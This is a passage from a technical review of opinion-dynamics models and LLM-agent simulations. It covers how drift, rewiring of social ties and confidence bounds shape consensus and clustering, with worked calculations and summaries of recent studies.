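Probine and colleagues call this effect "weakly identified", meaning that very different values of γ fit the data almost equally well. In the examples they plot, varying γ over its full range changed the error by about 1% at most. The best value for Llama was 0 on climate and 75, the highest they tried, on vaccines. One reason is that the neighbours' combined weight is so small that it hardly matters how the agent divides it. Drift probably makes this worse by bringing agents' opinions close together, which leaves few large gaps from which to estimate γ.

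The formula also cannot describe an agent that ignores all its neighbours. Because it rescales the weights to always add up to λₙ, an agent surrounded by opponents gives them as much combined weight as it would give allies. A Deffuant agent would ignore them.

### Two groups that never talk to each other

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the fitted values for Gemma 3 on climate, where drift improved the predictions least. Suppose half the agents start at −1, half start at +1, and there are no ties between the halves. Everyone within a half has the same opinion, so the neighbours' average equals the agent's own opinion, and γ makes no difference. The equation becomes:

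x(t+1) = (0.0812 + 0.6061) x(t) + 0.0051 x(0) + 0.3075 × 0.3452

x(t+1) = 0.6873 x(t) + 0.0051 x(0) + 0.1061

In the first step, the lower group moves to −0.6873 − 0.0051 + 0.1061 = −0.586, and the upper group to 0.6873 + 0.0051 + 0.1061 = 0.799. Repeating the step gives:

| Step | Lower group | Upper group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.586 | 0.799 | 1.385 |
| 2 | −0.302 | 0.660 | 0.962 |
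| 5 | 0.120 | 0.455 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.371 | 0.079 |

The groups stop moving when x(t+1) equals x(t):

x = (0.0051 x(0) + 0.1061) / (1 − 0.6873)

This gives 0.32 for the group that started at −1 and 0.36 for the group that started at +1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these positions are less than 0.02 apart, so most researchers would count the two groups as one cluster.

The Deffuant model would leave both groups where they started, because no agent has a neighbour with a different opinion. A shared drift can therefore erase clusters that the Deffuant model would preserve. A researcher who saw only the final opinions might conclude that the agents had a wide confidence bound, although neither group influenced the other.

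The result depends little on the choice of Gemma and climate. The share of the starting gap that remains is λ₀ / (λ₀ + β), which is at most 12% in all nine fits.

Real agents would be more scattered than this. For Gemma on climate, the full equation's largest error in variance during a run was 0.075 on average. If an error of that size occurred late in a run, when the equation predicts almost no spread, the agents' standard deviation would be about 0.27. The agents could then be in one loose cluster, or in two clusters that the equation did not predict.

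### Adding drift to the Deffuant model

Suppose that Deffuant agents meet as usual, but after each round of meetings every agent also moves a share β of the way to b:

xᵢ → xᵢ + β (b − xᵢ)

All opinions then converge to b, whatever the confidence bound and the network. When two agents compromise, both new opinions lie between the old ones, so meetings cannot increase the largest distance between any agent's opinion and b. Each round of drift reduces this distance by the share β, so it shrinks to zero.

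The bound ε still affects how the population gets there. Two clusters that are more than ε apart first approach each other through drift alone, and their members start to compromise once the gap has fallen to ε. This takes about

ln(gap / ε) / (−ln(1 − β))

rounds. If the clusters are 0.5 apart and ε is 0.2, they need three rounds with a β of 0.3, but 92 with a β of 0.01. If drift is weak, a short experiment could therefore show the clusters that the original Deffuant model predicts.

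Hegselmann and Krause proved a similar result for their own rule in 2006. They called the target the truth and the agents who give it weight truth seekers, though the result holds even if b is false. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) restates a version in which each agent has its own weight for the target, and all agents converge on it if every one of these weights is above zero. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that truth seekers still reach the target when other agents give it no weight, provided that the weights agents give each other within the bound do not become arbitrarily small. The other agents can end up elsewhere.

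If agents drift to different targets, drift can keep clusters apart or create them. For example, Dhayalkar's Llama and Gemma 3 populations ended more than 0.6 apart on two myths. A mixed population of the two models with a confidence bound of 0.3 could split by model even if all agents started with the same opinion.

### Does the pull last?

The argument also depends on the pull never fading. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) found that the pull fades within a few rounds in conversations between two agents.

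They tested six models on twelve topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Two agents with assigned opinions argued for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents how far they agreed with a statement, such as "Vaccinations are necessary for public health", and with its negation. Asking both ways separates an agent's view from a habit of agreeing, because an agent with a firm view gives opposite answers, while an agent with the habit agrees both times. For example, if an agent answers 2 to the statement and 0 to its negation on a scale from −2 to 2, half the difference suggests a view of 1 and half the sum suggests an agreement habit of 1.

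Brockers and colleagues then explained each change of opinion by four pulls: towards the other agent, towards a position specific to the topic, towards agreement, and towards the first speaker's opening opinion. The pull towards the topic's position, called drift here, was the best single predictor for all six models. Influence between agents tended to have a larger effect than drift for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these two models also changed their opinions least. The pull towards agreement was about as strong as drift in Llama 3.1, while Qwen2.5 tended to disagree.

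The choice of topics can change this ranking. An earlier version of the study, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), covered only three topics, and the agreement habit was the strongest influence on DolphinMixtral, a variant of Mixtral retrained to remove its alignment. With twelve topics, drift alone explained the most for this model too.

If the pull towards one position fades, clusters can survive. Suppose β starts at 0.3 and halves every round. The gap between two clusters would then shrink to (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.075) and so on, or about 51%, of its original size. Clusters that start at 0 and 1 would stop about 0.51 apart, so with an ε of 0.3 they would never merge. Probine and colleagues assumed constant weights, so we can't tell from their fits whether the pull fades in a population. It may fade faster between two agents, because they soon run out of new arguments.

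### Do all agents drift to the same place?

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested newer models in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* and found that drift depends on the model and on how firmly the prompt commits an agent to its side. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and each agent read what all the others wrote. In a control condition, the same agents repeatedly answered the opinion questionnaire without any discussion.

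With moderate personas, opinions started with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. For Claude Opus 5 agents, it fell to 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without, so discussion did not add to the agreement. For GPT-4.1 agents, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without, a rise that a pull towards a shared target would not produce.

Without discussion, every agent assigned a strong supporter or opponent persona stayed on its own side, in all five models tested. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still formed two clusters, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents were on their original side at the end. The study's term for this loss of an assigned stance is "alignment drift", but interaction causes it, so it is not drift in the sense used here.

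Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several rules to the discussions among moderate personas. A pull towards a common target fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They also tested a bounded-confidence rule, but it was not clearly the best fit for any of the six models. The populations were small, with at most five runs per condition, and the best rule changed for some models on a second topic.

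### Drift over a longer discussion

Drift was weaker in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) than the fits of Probine and colleagues would suggest. Thirty agents discussed one of eight claims for 33 rounds, each reading what four others wrote. Starting attitudes were the same for every claim. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average attitude fell by 0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 for the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality.

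The variance fell by 29% to 45% on every claim, and the size of the fall was almost unrelated to how far the average moved. A shared pull towards one position could explain both findings. The strength of the pull would determine how much the variance falls, and the distance between that position and the starting average would determine how far the average moves. But influence between neighbours also reduces variance, and the study has no runs with isolated agents to separate the two effects.

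Nasim and Fay also divided some populations into two communities with mostly opposing views, in which ties within a community were four times as likely as ties across. The variance between the communities gives the approximate gap between their average opinions:

| Claim | Gap at the start | Gap after 33 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth can be decoupled from carbon emissions | 0.89 | 0.72 |
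| Vaccination has reduced child mortality | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The communities moved closer together but remained clearly separate. One reason may be that the simulation gave each agent's first opinion a fixed weight of 0.3 each time the agent revised its view.

Nasim and Fay mainly studied how two opposing campaigns affect such a population. Each campaign could send its messages early, late or evenly over time. They replayed the same deliveries to numerical agents with a confidence bound of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that model, the only stable outcome was for both campaigns to send their messages late, and the same was true at wider bounds of 0.3 and 0.5. With LLM agents, no pair of schedules was stable, because the campaign for the claim did best when the two schedules did not overlap, while its opponent generally did best when they overlapped.

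Each result compares a population exposed to campaigns with the same population without them, so average drift cannot explain the difference. But most pairs of schedules had only eight runs, and the pattern appeared in 81% of statistical resamples.

### Where drift may come from

Training plays a part. Brockers and colleagues found that agents usually drifted towards a position close to the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. That position was near the scientific consensus on topics such as climate change, and closer to neutral on matters of taste.

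They also trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on 725 messages with a different stance. The version trained on the strongest rejection of climate concerns drifted towards disagreement. Other models that were given that opinion only in a prompt did not. This shows that training can change the position a model drifts towards, but not which stage of training set the original position.

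Probine and colleagues suspect that drift comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond. They argue that post-training may give models a consistent stance on health misinformation, since including drift tended to improve predictions most on vaccines. DolphinMixtral's agents still converged on a common position after the model was retrained, which is some evidence that post-training isn't the only source of drift, though the retraining may not have removed all effects of the original post-training.

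A model's views can also affect what agents write. In Nasim and Fay's experiment, the campaign agent assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. An ordinary agent might similarly argue weakly for its assigned opinion, or argue against it, which would look like a change of mind.

Some drift has nothing to do with the topic. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a grid, told each one whether its four neighbours' states were "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. There was no claim to judge, but three small models still strongly preferred one answer. De Nobili described their choices with this formula:

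ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = 2 (h + J k)

Here k is the number of neighbours with "yes" minus the number with "no", J measures their influence, and h measures the built-in preference. For Llama 3.1 at the lowest temperature, where output is least random, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With these values, an agent with four neighbours at "no" has a 94% chance of choosing "yes". When De Nobili swapped the two labels, the Llama population mostly chose the opposite state, so its preference was for the word "yes".

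A similar habit could explain part of the drift that Probine and colleagues measured. Their target b was positive in all nine fits, so agents always moved towards the supporting side. The scoring program could also make b positive if it rated posts as more favourable than the prompts it used to score the agents' first opinions. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that b may combine the model's views, the prompt, post-training and the scoring method.

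Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues avoid some of this confusion. Half of their six questions favour subsidies and half oppose them, so a tendency to agree with everything cancels out, and the control condition shows how agents move without discussion. But agents in the control also don't write statements, so the difference between the two conditions could come from writing as well as from reading others' statements. Separating these effects would require a third condition in which agents write statements that no other agent reads. Researchers could find out which stage of training causes drift by running the same discussion with a model from before and after post-training.

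## What happens when agents can cut ties and form new ones?

On a fixed network, two agents stay neighbours however much they disagree, but social media users can unfollow people and follow others. In bounded-confidence models, this rewiring makes it harder for the whole population to agree but leaves fewer agents outside the large clusters. We don't yet know whether either prediction holds for LLM agents. In the most detailed study so far, language models chose whom to unfollow, but the network started out divided and the agents could only choose whom to follow from a short list.

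### Adding rewiring to the Deffuant model

Kozma and Barrat added one parameter to the Deffuant model. The rewiring rate w, between 0 and 1, sets how often agents try to replace a neighbour instead of talking to one. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a random agent i and one of its neighbours, j.
2. With probability w, check whether their opinions differ by more than ε. If they do, cut the tie and connect i to a random agent who is not yet its neighbour.
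3. Otherwise, apply the Deffuant rule.

The number of ties stays the same. Agents don't know a new neighbour's opinion in advance, so they search by trial and error. If opinions are evenly spread and ε is 0.1, an agent in the middle of the scale can talk to 20% of the others, so it needs five attempts on average to find a suitable neighbour, while an agent at either end needs ten.

With rewiring, the process stops only when every tie connects two agents with the same opinion, so each opinion cluster ends up as a separate network. On a fixed network, ties between clusters remain, but the agents they connect no longer influence each other.

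### More camps and fewer strays

Rewiring has opposite effects on large and small clusters. It helps isolated agents because they can form new links. In one example, Kozma and Barrat simulated 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 5 and a confidence bound of 0.15. On the fixed network, the agents ended up in a few large clusters and many small groups. With rewiring (w = 0.7), the small groups disappeared.

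On fixed networks, the population breaks into tiny groups when ε is below about 1/(2k̄), where k̄ is the mean degree. Rewiring also prevents this, because agents with too few compatible neighbours can find others, so large clusters form however low the bound is. This could matter for LLM experiments on sparse networks.

But rewiring makes it easier for a population to split into large camps. Two groups that are more than ε apart can still merge if agents between them keep talking to both sides. When agents can rewire, the two groups cut their direct ties, and the few agents in between may be all that connects them. If those agents join one side, the split is permanent. Avoiding two large camps therefore requires a higher ε than the 0.256 that Kozma and Barrat found on fixed networks, and the required ε rises with w.

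| | Fixed network | Network with rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Bound needed to avoid two large camps | About 0.256 | Higher, and rising with w |
| Agents in small leftover groups | A constant share of the population | A share that shrinks towards zero in large populations |
| Very low bound | Small groups and single agents only | Large clusters |
| Ties between clusters at the end | Many | None |

The follow-up *Consensus formation on coevolving networks* (Kozma and Barrat, 2008) examines the structure of the clusters. Just above the confidence bound at which the population splits, the single large cluster typically consists of communities joined by only a few agents or ties, so a population can agree and still be close to breaking apart.

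### A model in which rewiring helps consensus

*Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (Gargiulo and Huet, 2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The model placed 5,000 agents in 500 groups. Each agent had ties to everyone in its group, about nine others, and to about five agents outside it. An agent whose opinion was more than ε from its group's average could move to another group where it already had a tie, and was more likely to choose a group whose average was close to its own opinion. When agents could move this way, the ε needed for consensus fell from 0.5 to about 0.3.

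The two results are compatible because Gargiulo and Huet counted a run as consensus only if no agents remained outside the main cluster. Rewiring can lower the confidence bound needed for such a consensus while raising the bound needed to avoid two large clusters.

Gargiulo and Huet give two reasons why no agents in their model are left behind at the extremes. First, group averages start near 0.5 but differ slightly by chance, so an agent with an extreme opinion can usually find a group a little closer to it and then move to the centre with that group. Second, opinions converge more slowly than on the fixed network, which gives extreme agents more time to join such a group.

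### How long it takes

Kozma and Barrat distinguish three processes that run at different speeds:

- Isolated agents find someone to talk to. The time this takes is proportional to 1/(wε).
- Agents compromise with their compatible neighbours until each cluster has a single opinion. This takes longer when w is high, because agents then spend fewer steps talking.
- Agents cut the remaining ties between clusters. This time is proportional to k̄(1 − 2ε)/(wε).

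At low rewiring rates, the last process is the slowest. It takes about 2.7 times as long with a bound of 0.1 as with a bound of 0.2, because agents have more ties to cut and each search for a new neighbour is less likely to succeed. If an experiment ends too early, opinions may have settled into clusters while the network still looks well connected. At high rewiring rates, agents can replace all their distant neighbours before their own opinions change much.

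Some populations take a long time to reach consensus. Kozma and Barrat saw groups cut most of the ties between them and still merge, because a few agents kept ties to both. The merging was very slow because so few ties remained. A run that looks permanently split may therefore need many more steps before we can tell whether it will merge.

### Rewiring with a soft threshold

Rewiring matters even more if influence fades as the difference in opinion grows, instead of stopping at ε. Kozma and Barrat's soft rule, which works this way, always leads to consensus on a fixed, connected network because neighbours who disagree eventually compromise. If agents can rewire, they may cut the tie before they compromise.

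When two neighbours who differ by more than ε try to rewire under this rule, they cut their tie with this probability:

p = 1 − e^(1 − gap/ε)

The probability that an attempt to rewire succeeds is 1 minus the probability that two neighbours compromise when they try to talk. If ε is 0.1 and the neighbours are 0.5 apart, an attempt to talk succeeds 1.8% of the time and an attempt to rewire succeeds 98.2% of the time. If agents try both equally often (w = 0.5), they are 54 times as likely to cut the tie as to compromise. If they try to rewire in 1% of steps, they are nearly twice as likely to compromise as to cut the tie.

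With rewiring, the soft rule gives much the same results as the sharp one. The population agrees if ε is high and splits if it is low, and the ε needed for agreement again rises with w. The number of clusters therefore depends less on the exact form of the threshold when the network can change than when it is fixed.

This helps predict what LLM agents will do, because experiments have not found a distance at which they stop responding to each other. For lasting clusters to form on a changing network, it's enough that agents respond less to distant opinions and tend to cut ties with agents who hold them. But a constant drift towards one shared position would still bring the clusters' opinions together, even if no ties remained between them.

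### A separate limit for cutting ties

Kozma and Barrat assume that agents cut ties at the same difference of opinion at which they stop influencing each other. But some people unfollow a person who could still have persuaded them, while others keep in touch with relatives whose politics they ignore. In *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, Kan, Feng and Porter therefore use two limits. The confidence bound ε is the largest difference at which agents influence each other, and the tolerance β is the largest difference at which they keep a tie.

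The main simulations use 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 10. Each step first cuts one random tie between agents whose opinions differ by more than β. One of the two agents then gets a new neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to 1 minus the gap between its opinion and the agent's. Finally, five random pairs of neighbours apply the Deffuant rule with μ = 0.1.

This preference for similar agents is fairly weak. In a population with evenly spread opinions, an agent with an opinion of 0.5 has a 56% chance of choosing a new neighbour within 0.24 of its own opinion, compared with 48% if it chose at random.

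Without rewiring, these populations needed a confidence bound of about 0.26 to avoid a split, but with rewiring and a low tolerance they needed up to about 0.34. A bound of 0.3 could therefore lead to one large cluster or two, depending on how readily agents cut ties.

The effect was weaker in networks of 5,000 agents with a mean degree of 50, where the threshold was about 0.28 whatever the tolerance. Rewiring still made consensus less likely just below that threshold. At a bound of 0.26, almost half of the runs without rewiring reached consensus, compared with fewer than 20% of the runs with rewiring at a tolerance of 0.1.

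The weaker effect in the larger networks may be due to slower rewiring rather than population size. These networks had 25 times as many ties, but Kan and colleagues let agents cut only five times as many per step. Each agent updated its opinion as often as before, so ties changed more slowly relative to opinions. In preliminary runs with faster rewiring, some populations split even at a bound of 0.4.

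Kan and colleagues also found populations that agreed but were still split into subgroups with almost identical opinions. In one run, with a bound of 0.24 and a tolerance of 0.32, all opinions ended near the centre, in two subgroups only about 0.0003 apart. The network showed signs of the same split. Such splits tend to happen when opinions converge about as fast as the network divides. Kan and colleagues suspect that agents who start near 0.5 hold these populations together.

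No method of scoring an LLM agent's text could detect a difference of 0.0003, so researchers who measured only opinions would report consensus. If they measured only ties, they might report echo chambers.

A low tolerance can also strand agents with extreme opinions. When β was 0.1, the number of small clusters rose as ε rose, although we would expect more open-minded agents to form fewer of them. Suppose ε is 0.4, most agents have gathered at 0.5 and one is still at 0.15. The others could persuade it, because the gap of 0.35 is smaller than ε, but they have probably cut their ties to it already. A higher ε makes this more likely because the majority reaches the centre sooner.

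Sasahara and colleagues (2021) adapted the bounded-confidence model to social media by simulating users who read messages, repost them and unfollow other users. In their simulations, social influence and unfollowing sped up the formation of echo chambers. Their model is the basis for the most detailed comparison with LLM agents.

### Language models that choose whom to follow

That comparison comes from Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. They started with real social media users and let language models continue the discussion. Their three datasets covered COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine on Twitter, and the 2024 US election on Bluesky. From each, the researchers took about 1,000 very active users, their posts and the network of reposts between them.

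In each of 2,000 steps, a random user saw a few posts, and a language model wrote that user's next post. With probability p, the user could then change whom they followed. The model read recent posts by the user's connections and could unfollow one of them. It then read posts by five others the user did not yet follow and had to choose one to follow. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2 72B, with five runs each.

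The researchers compared the simulated networks with the real ones on several measures, including modularity, which is the share of ties that fall within communities minus the share expected by chance. High modularity means the network divides into separate communities. They also checked whether the simulation gave the right new stance (for, against or neutral) to users who had changed theirs. They compared the language models with the equations of Sasahara and colleagues and with a baseline that rewired ties and changed opinions at random.

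| | COVID-19 vaccines | War in Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity error, language models | 0.026–0.029 | 0.019–0.023 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Modularity error, equations | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Modularity error, random | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Correct new stances, language models | 34–40% | 39–46% | 37–45% |
| Correct new stances, equations | 34% | 41% | 40% |
| Correct new stances, random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

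All five language models reproduced modularity better than the equations did, but the equations came closer on some other measures. On the election data, the equations did better than every language model at reproducing the average distance between users in the network and assortativity, the tendency of similar users to connect.

The language models predicted changes of stance little better than the equations did. The equations beat two of the five models on Ukraine and three on the election. Guessing at random between the two stances a user did not previously hold would be right for 50% of the users who changed, more than any model managed. But it would be wrong for every user who kept their stance, and most users never change theirs. When Gu and colleagues counted all users, the language models typically got 80% to 90% right.

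### How much the comparison says about bounded confidence

The good match on modularity may partly reflect how little the networks changed. With 2,000 steps and about 1,000 users, each user had two turns on average. Gu and colleagues report that the best match to the real networks came with a rewiring probability p of 0.03 for the election, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine, or about 60, 400 and 1,000 rewiring attempts per run. With so few changes to the election network, most of its structure comes from the data. Tuning p this way also favours the language models unless p is also tuned for the equations.

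We can't tell from this comparison whether a bounded-confidence model with the right ε would have done better, because the equations that Gu and colleagues print have no confidence bound. Under these equations, a user moves towards the average opinion of its neighbours, unfollows the neighbour whose opinion differs most from its own and follows the candidate whose opinion is most similar. This preference for similar opinions is stronger than in the models of Kozma and Barrat or Kan and colleagues, and could explain why the equations tended to divide the network too much.

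The measure of assortativity also has a problem. Gu and colleagues define it as the tendency of users with similar opinions to connect, and report a value of about −0.27 for one simulation of the vaccine debate. If the measure is based on opinions, users were connected mainly to others who disagreed with them, which would be odd in a network that the researchers describe as containing echo chambers. A negative value would make more sense if it were calculated from users' number of ties, because popular accounts often have ties mainly to less popular ones.

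### Why more rewiring made the network less divided

In the vaccine simulations, modularity fell faster when users rewired more often. Bounded-confidence models seem to predict the opposite, but they usually start from a random network with no communities, whereas the vaccine network was already divided.

The short list of candidates also affects how divided the network becomes. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured a modularity of 0.71 for the real vaccine network in an earlier simulation study, *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*. A network with ten equal communities has this modularity if 81% of ties are within communities, because modularity subtracts the 10% expected by chance. If a user sees five random candidates, the chance that at least one belongs to its own community is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so even users who always prefer their own community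 would form at most 41% of their new ties within it. If they unfollow people from all communities in proportion to their existing ties, the network becomes less divided.

Results for other kinds of list support this explanation. Gu and colleagues tried five ways of choosing candidates in the vaccine simulations:

| Candidates | Final modularity |
|---|---|
| Users with the most similar posts | 0.745 |
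| Friends of friends | 0.711 |
| Users with the least similar posts | 0.694 |
| Random users | 0.689 |
| Users farthest away in the network | 0.679 |

The language model always made the final choice, but the platform's list affected how divided the network became. A bounded-confidence model of such a platform would need to introduce agents to new neighbours in the same way as the recommendation system.

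The study also reports "stance polarisation", which is the difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the population divides into two equal camps. Friend-of-friend recommendations increased this measure, which means that posts became more one-sided, not that the population split into two clusters.

### Do LLM agents cut ties because they disagree?

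In bounded-confidence models, agents cut ties only to people whose opinions are far from their own. If users in the vaccine network had followed this rule, they would mostly have cut ties between communities, and modularity could have risen even with random candidates. Modularity fell instead, which suggests that they often unfollowed people in their own community.

The models' explanations are consistent with this. Gu and colleagues sorted them by keywords and found that the models often gave redundant posts, or posts with little information, as the reason for unfollowing someone. A neighbour whose posts are redundant probably agrees with the agent, and a bounded-confidence agent would never drop such a neighbour. The models also mentioned emotional tone, moral values and how useful the posts were. But the models gave these explanations after choosing, so the stated reasons may not be the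 real ones.

Different models often made different choices. When Gu and colleagues gave pairs of models identical prompts, the two models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58% to 74% of cases, on whom to follow in roughly half, and on both in only about 30%. Agreement on whom to follow was above chance, since two models choosing at random among five candidates would agree 20% of the time. Even so, a tolerance measured for one model may not apply to another.

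Data from such simulations would allow a more direct test. For every decision, researchers could score the opinions of the user and all its connections, then calculate how a connection's chance of being unfollowed depends on the gap between its opinion and the user's. If the chance rose sharply at some distance, that distance would be an estimate of β, whereas a flat curve would mean that the models choose for other reasons.

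### Other simulations with changing networks

The 2025 simulation comes from the same four researchers, so it isn't independent evidence. It used six language models and two of the three datasets. On the Ukraine data, the real network had a modularity of 0.371, compared with 0.384 for Gemini's network and 0.414 for the equations' network, so the equations again divided the network too much. On the vaccine data, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also divided the network too much, with modularities of about 0.73 compared with 0.71 for the real one. The simulated vaccine networks became about a third sparser, which makes their structure harder to compare with the real network's. Requiring users to follow someone new whenever they unfollow someone, as in the later study, avoids most of this problem.

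Both studies also include a simulation with invented users, most of whom began with a nearly neutral opinion on COVID-19 vaccines. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents moved towards a shared positive view. The ChatGPT result is one of the few cases in which LLM agents with ordinary prompts formed opposing camps. But neither study reports the same simulation on a fixed network, so we don't know whether rewiring caused the split. The Gemini agents may have moved towards a positive view because the model often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when the researchers told it to oppose vaccines.

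In *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule to set the ties instead. They took 50 starting opinions on gun control and 50 on abortion from Reddit comments. After every round, they connected each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to that agent's first opinion. Each population consisted of agents running on the language model Phi-4, Friedkin–Johnsen agents, or a mixture of the two.

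Communities of like-minded agents formed in every population, whatever the starting network. This is unsurprising, since the rule replaced all ties after the first round. The LLM agents ended up less divided than the Friedkin–Johnsen agents:

| | LLM agents | Friedkin–Johnsen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions, gun control | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Variance of opinions, abortion | 0.35 | 0.58 |
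| Modularity above chance, gun control | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Modularity above chance, abortion | 0.19 | 0.42 |

After the first exchange, both kinds of agent had moved towards the middle, and their opinions had a variance of about 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The new ties then connected them to agents near their first opinions. This let the Friedkin–Johnsen agents return close to their starting positions, but the LLM agents returned only part of the way.

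The LLM agents still disagreed considerably. When they discussed gun control, the variance of their opinions was about 0.25, which is what two equal camps at −0.5 and 0.5 would have. Agents in many fixed-network experiments agreed more. Rewiring may have preserved the disagreement, but so may the prompt, which reminded each agent of its opening statement in every round. There was no fixed network for comparison.

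We can't learn much about a confidence bound from the experiment either. If 50 opinions are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the five nearest neighbours are within about 0.06 of an agent in the middle and within about 0.1 of an agent at either end. Agents with a bound slightly above 0.1 would then talk to the same neighbours as agents with a bound of 0.5. To measure the bound, researchers would need to give agents some distant neighbours as well.

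Jiang and colleagues cite larger simulations by Piao and colleagues, who observed polarisation in networks that thousands of LLM agents had built. If the agents chose their own ties, their simulations are closer to the theory than a rule that always picks the nearest five agents.

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) use "coevolution" to mean that agents' beliefs change together, while the ties between them stay fixed. They ran 48 agents for ten rounds on 32 networks, using statements about what various drugs treat. In populations that mixed general and specialist versions of Llama 3, the share of agents giving the most common answer rose from about 70% to nearly 90%.

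Savcisens and colleagues then tried to predict how this share would change. A model that used the distribution of beliefs in the whole population did slightly better than one that used the beliefs of each agent's neighbours. This suggests that it mattered little who was connected to whom in this experiment, where agents were not grouped by belief and most neighbourhoods probably resembled the population. If agents had cut ties to those who disagreed, neighbourhoods could have become very different, and the population-wide distribution might have been a worse predictor.

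### Platforms where only AI agents post

Agents on Moltbook can choose whom to answer, so data from the site might show whether they prefer like-minded partners when no researcher imposes a rewiring rule. Researchers have studied the site's network in some detail, but none seem to have published a measurement of homophily by opinion.

The available networks are also hard to compare with those in the models. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) defines a tie as one agent commenting on another's post or replying to another's comment. These comments and replies can express agreement or start an argument. Two agents who often contradict each other would therefore have a strong tie in this network, while a bounded-confidence model with rewiring would predict that they cut ties.

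*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares Moltbook's network with random networks in which every agent has the same number of ties. Moltbook's network has fewer connected groups of three agents than we would expect by chance, so differences in how active agents are don't fully explain its structure. The comparison doesn't measure whether connected agents agree. Communities could form around programming or philosophy even if their members disagree about everything else.

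*MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over one month, reports behaviour closer to the theory. The agents rarely escalate conflicts with each other and tend to disengage instead. If agents stop replying to those they disagree with, the effect would be similar to cutting ties. But an agent can also withdraw because a discussion has become hostile, or because its program moves on to a new post. Agents also do not always disengage, since early hostile posts made later replies in the same thread more hostile.

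To measure homophily on such a site, researchers would need to score the agents' opinions on a topic before they interact, then check whether pairs with similar opinions reply to each other more often than other pairs in the same community. Scoring opinions only afterwards wouldn't be enough, because agents who talk to each other may become more alike. Researchers would also need to account for which posts the site shows each agent, since an agent can't reply to a post it never sees.

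## When do opinions become extreme?

A population of Deffuant agents cannot become more extreme. At any μ, with any confidence bound and on any network, compromise never widens the range of opinions or raises their average distance from the centre of the scale. Suppose μ is 1/2 and agents at 0.5 and 0.9 meet. Both move to 0.7, so the first ends up 0.2 further from the centre and the second 0.2 closer, which leaves the average distance unchanged. If the two start on opposite sides of the centre, at 0.3 and 0.7, both move to 0.5, and their total distance from the centre falls from 0.4 to 0.

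A low confidence bound can still leave agents near the ends of the opinion scale. With a bound of 0.05, the usual spacing between large clusters puts the outermost ones about 0.07 from the ends. But the members of those clusters already held similar views at the start.

Theorists model how extreme opinions take over by dropping the assumption that two interacting agents shift their opinions equally, or by letting agents push each other's opinions apart. The opinions of LLM agents also drift, which can carry a whole population to one extreme without either mechanism.

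### Confident extremists and uncertain moderates

Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, asked how opinions that start at the margins can become the norm, as in Germany in the 1930s. Their relative agreement model gives each agent an uncertainty u as well as an opinion x. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and an agent's range runs from x − u to x + u. When agent i talks to agent j, its influence depends on how much their ranges overlap:

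h = min(xᵢ + uᵢ, xⱼ + uⱼ) − max(xᵢ − uᵢ, xⱼ − uⱼ)

If the overlap h is larger than uᵢ, agent j changes both its opinion and its uncertainty:

xⱼ → xⱼ + μ (h/uᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

uⱼ → uⱼ + μ (h/uᵢ − 1)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

Otherwise, agent j ignores agent i. The factor h/uᵢ − 1, called the relative agreement, reaches its maximum of 1 when agent i's whole range lies inside agent j's. In the same meeting, agent j influences agent i by the same formulas with i and j swapped.

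If both agents have the same uncertainty u, the factor simplifies to 1 − gap/u. Influence then decreases linearly with the gap and reaches zero at a gap of u, without the sudden drop of the Deffuant rule. If all agents in a population have the same uncertainty u, they form about 1/u clusters, much like a Deffuant population.

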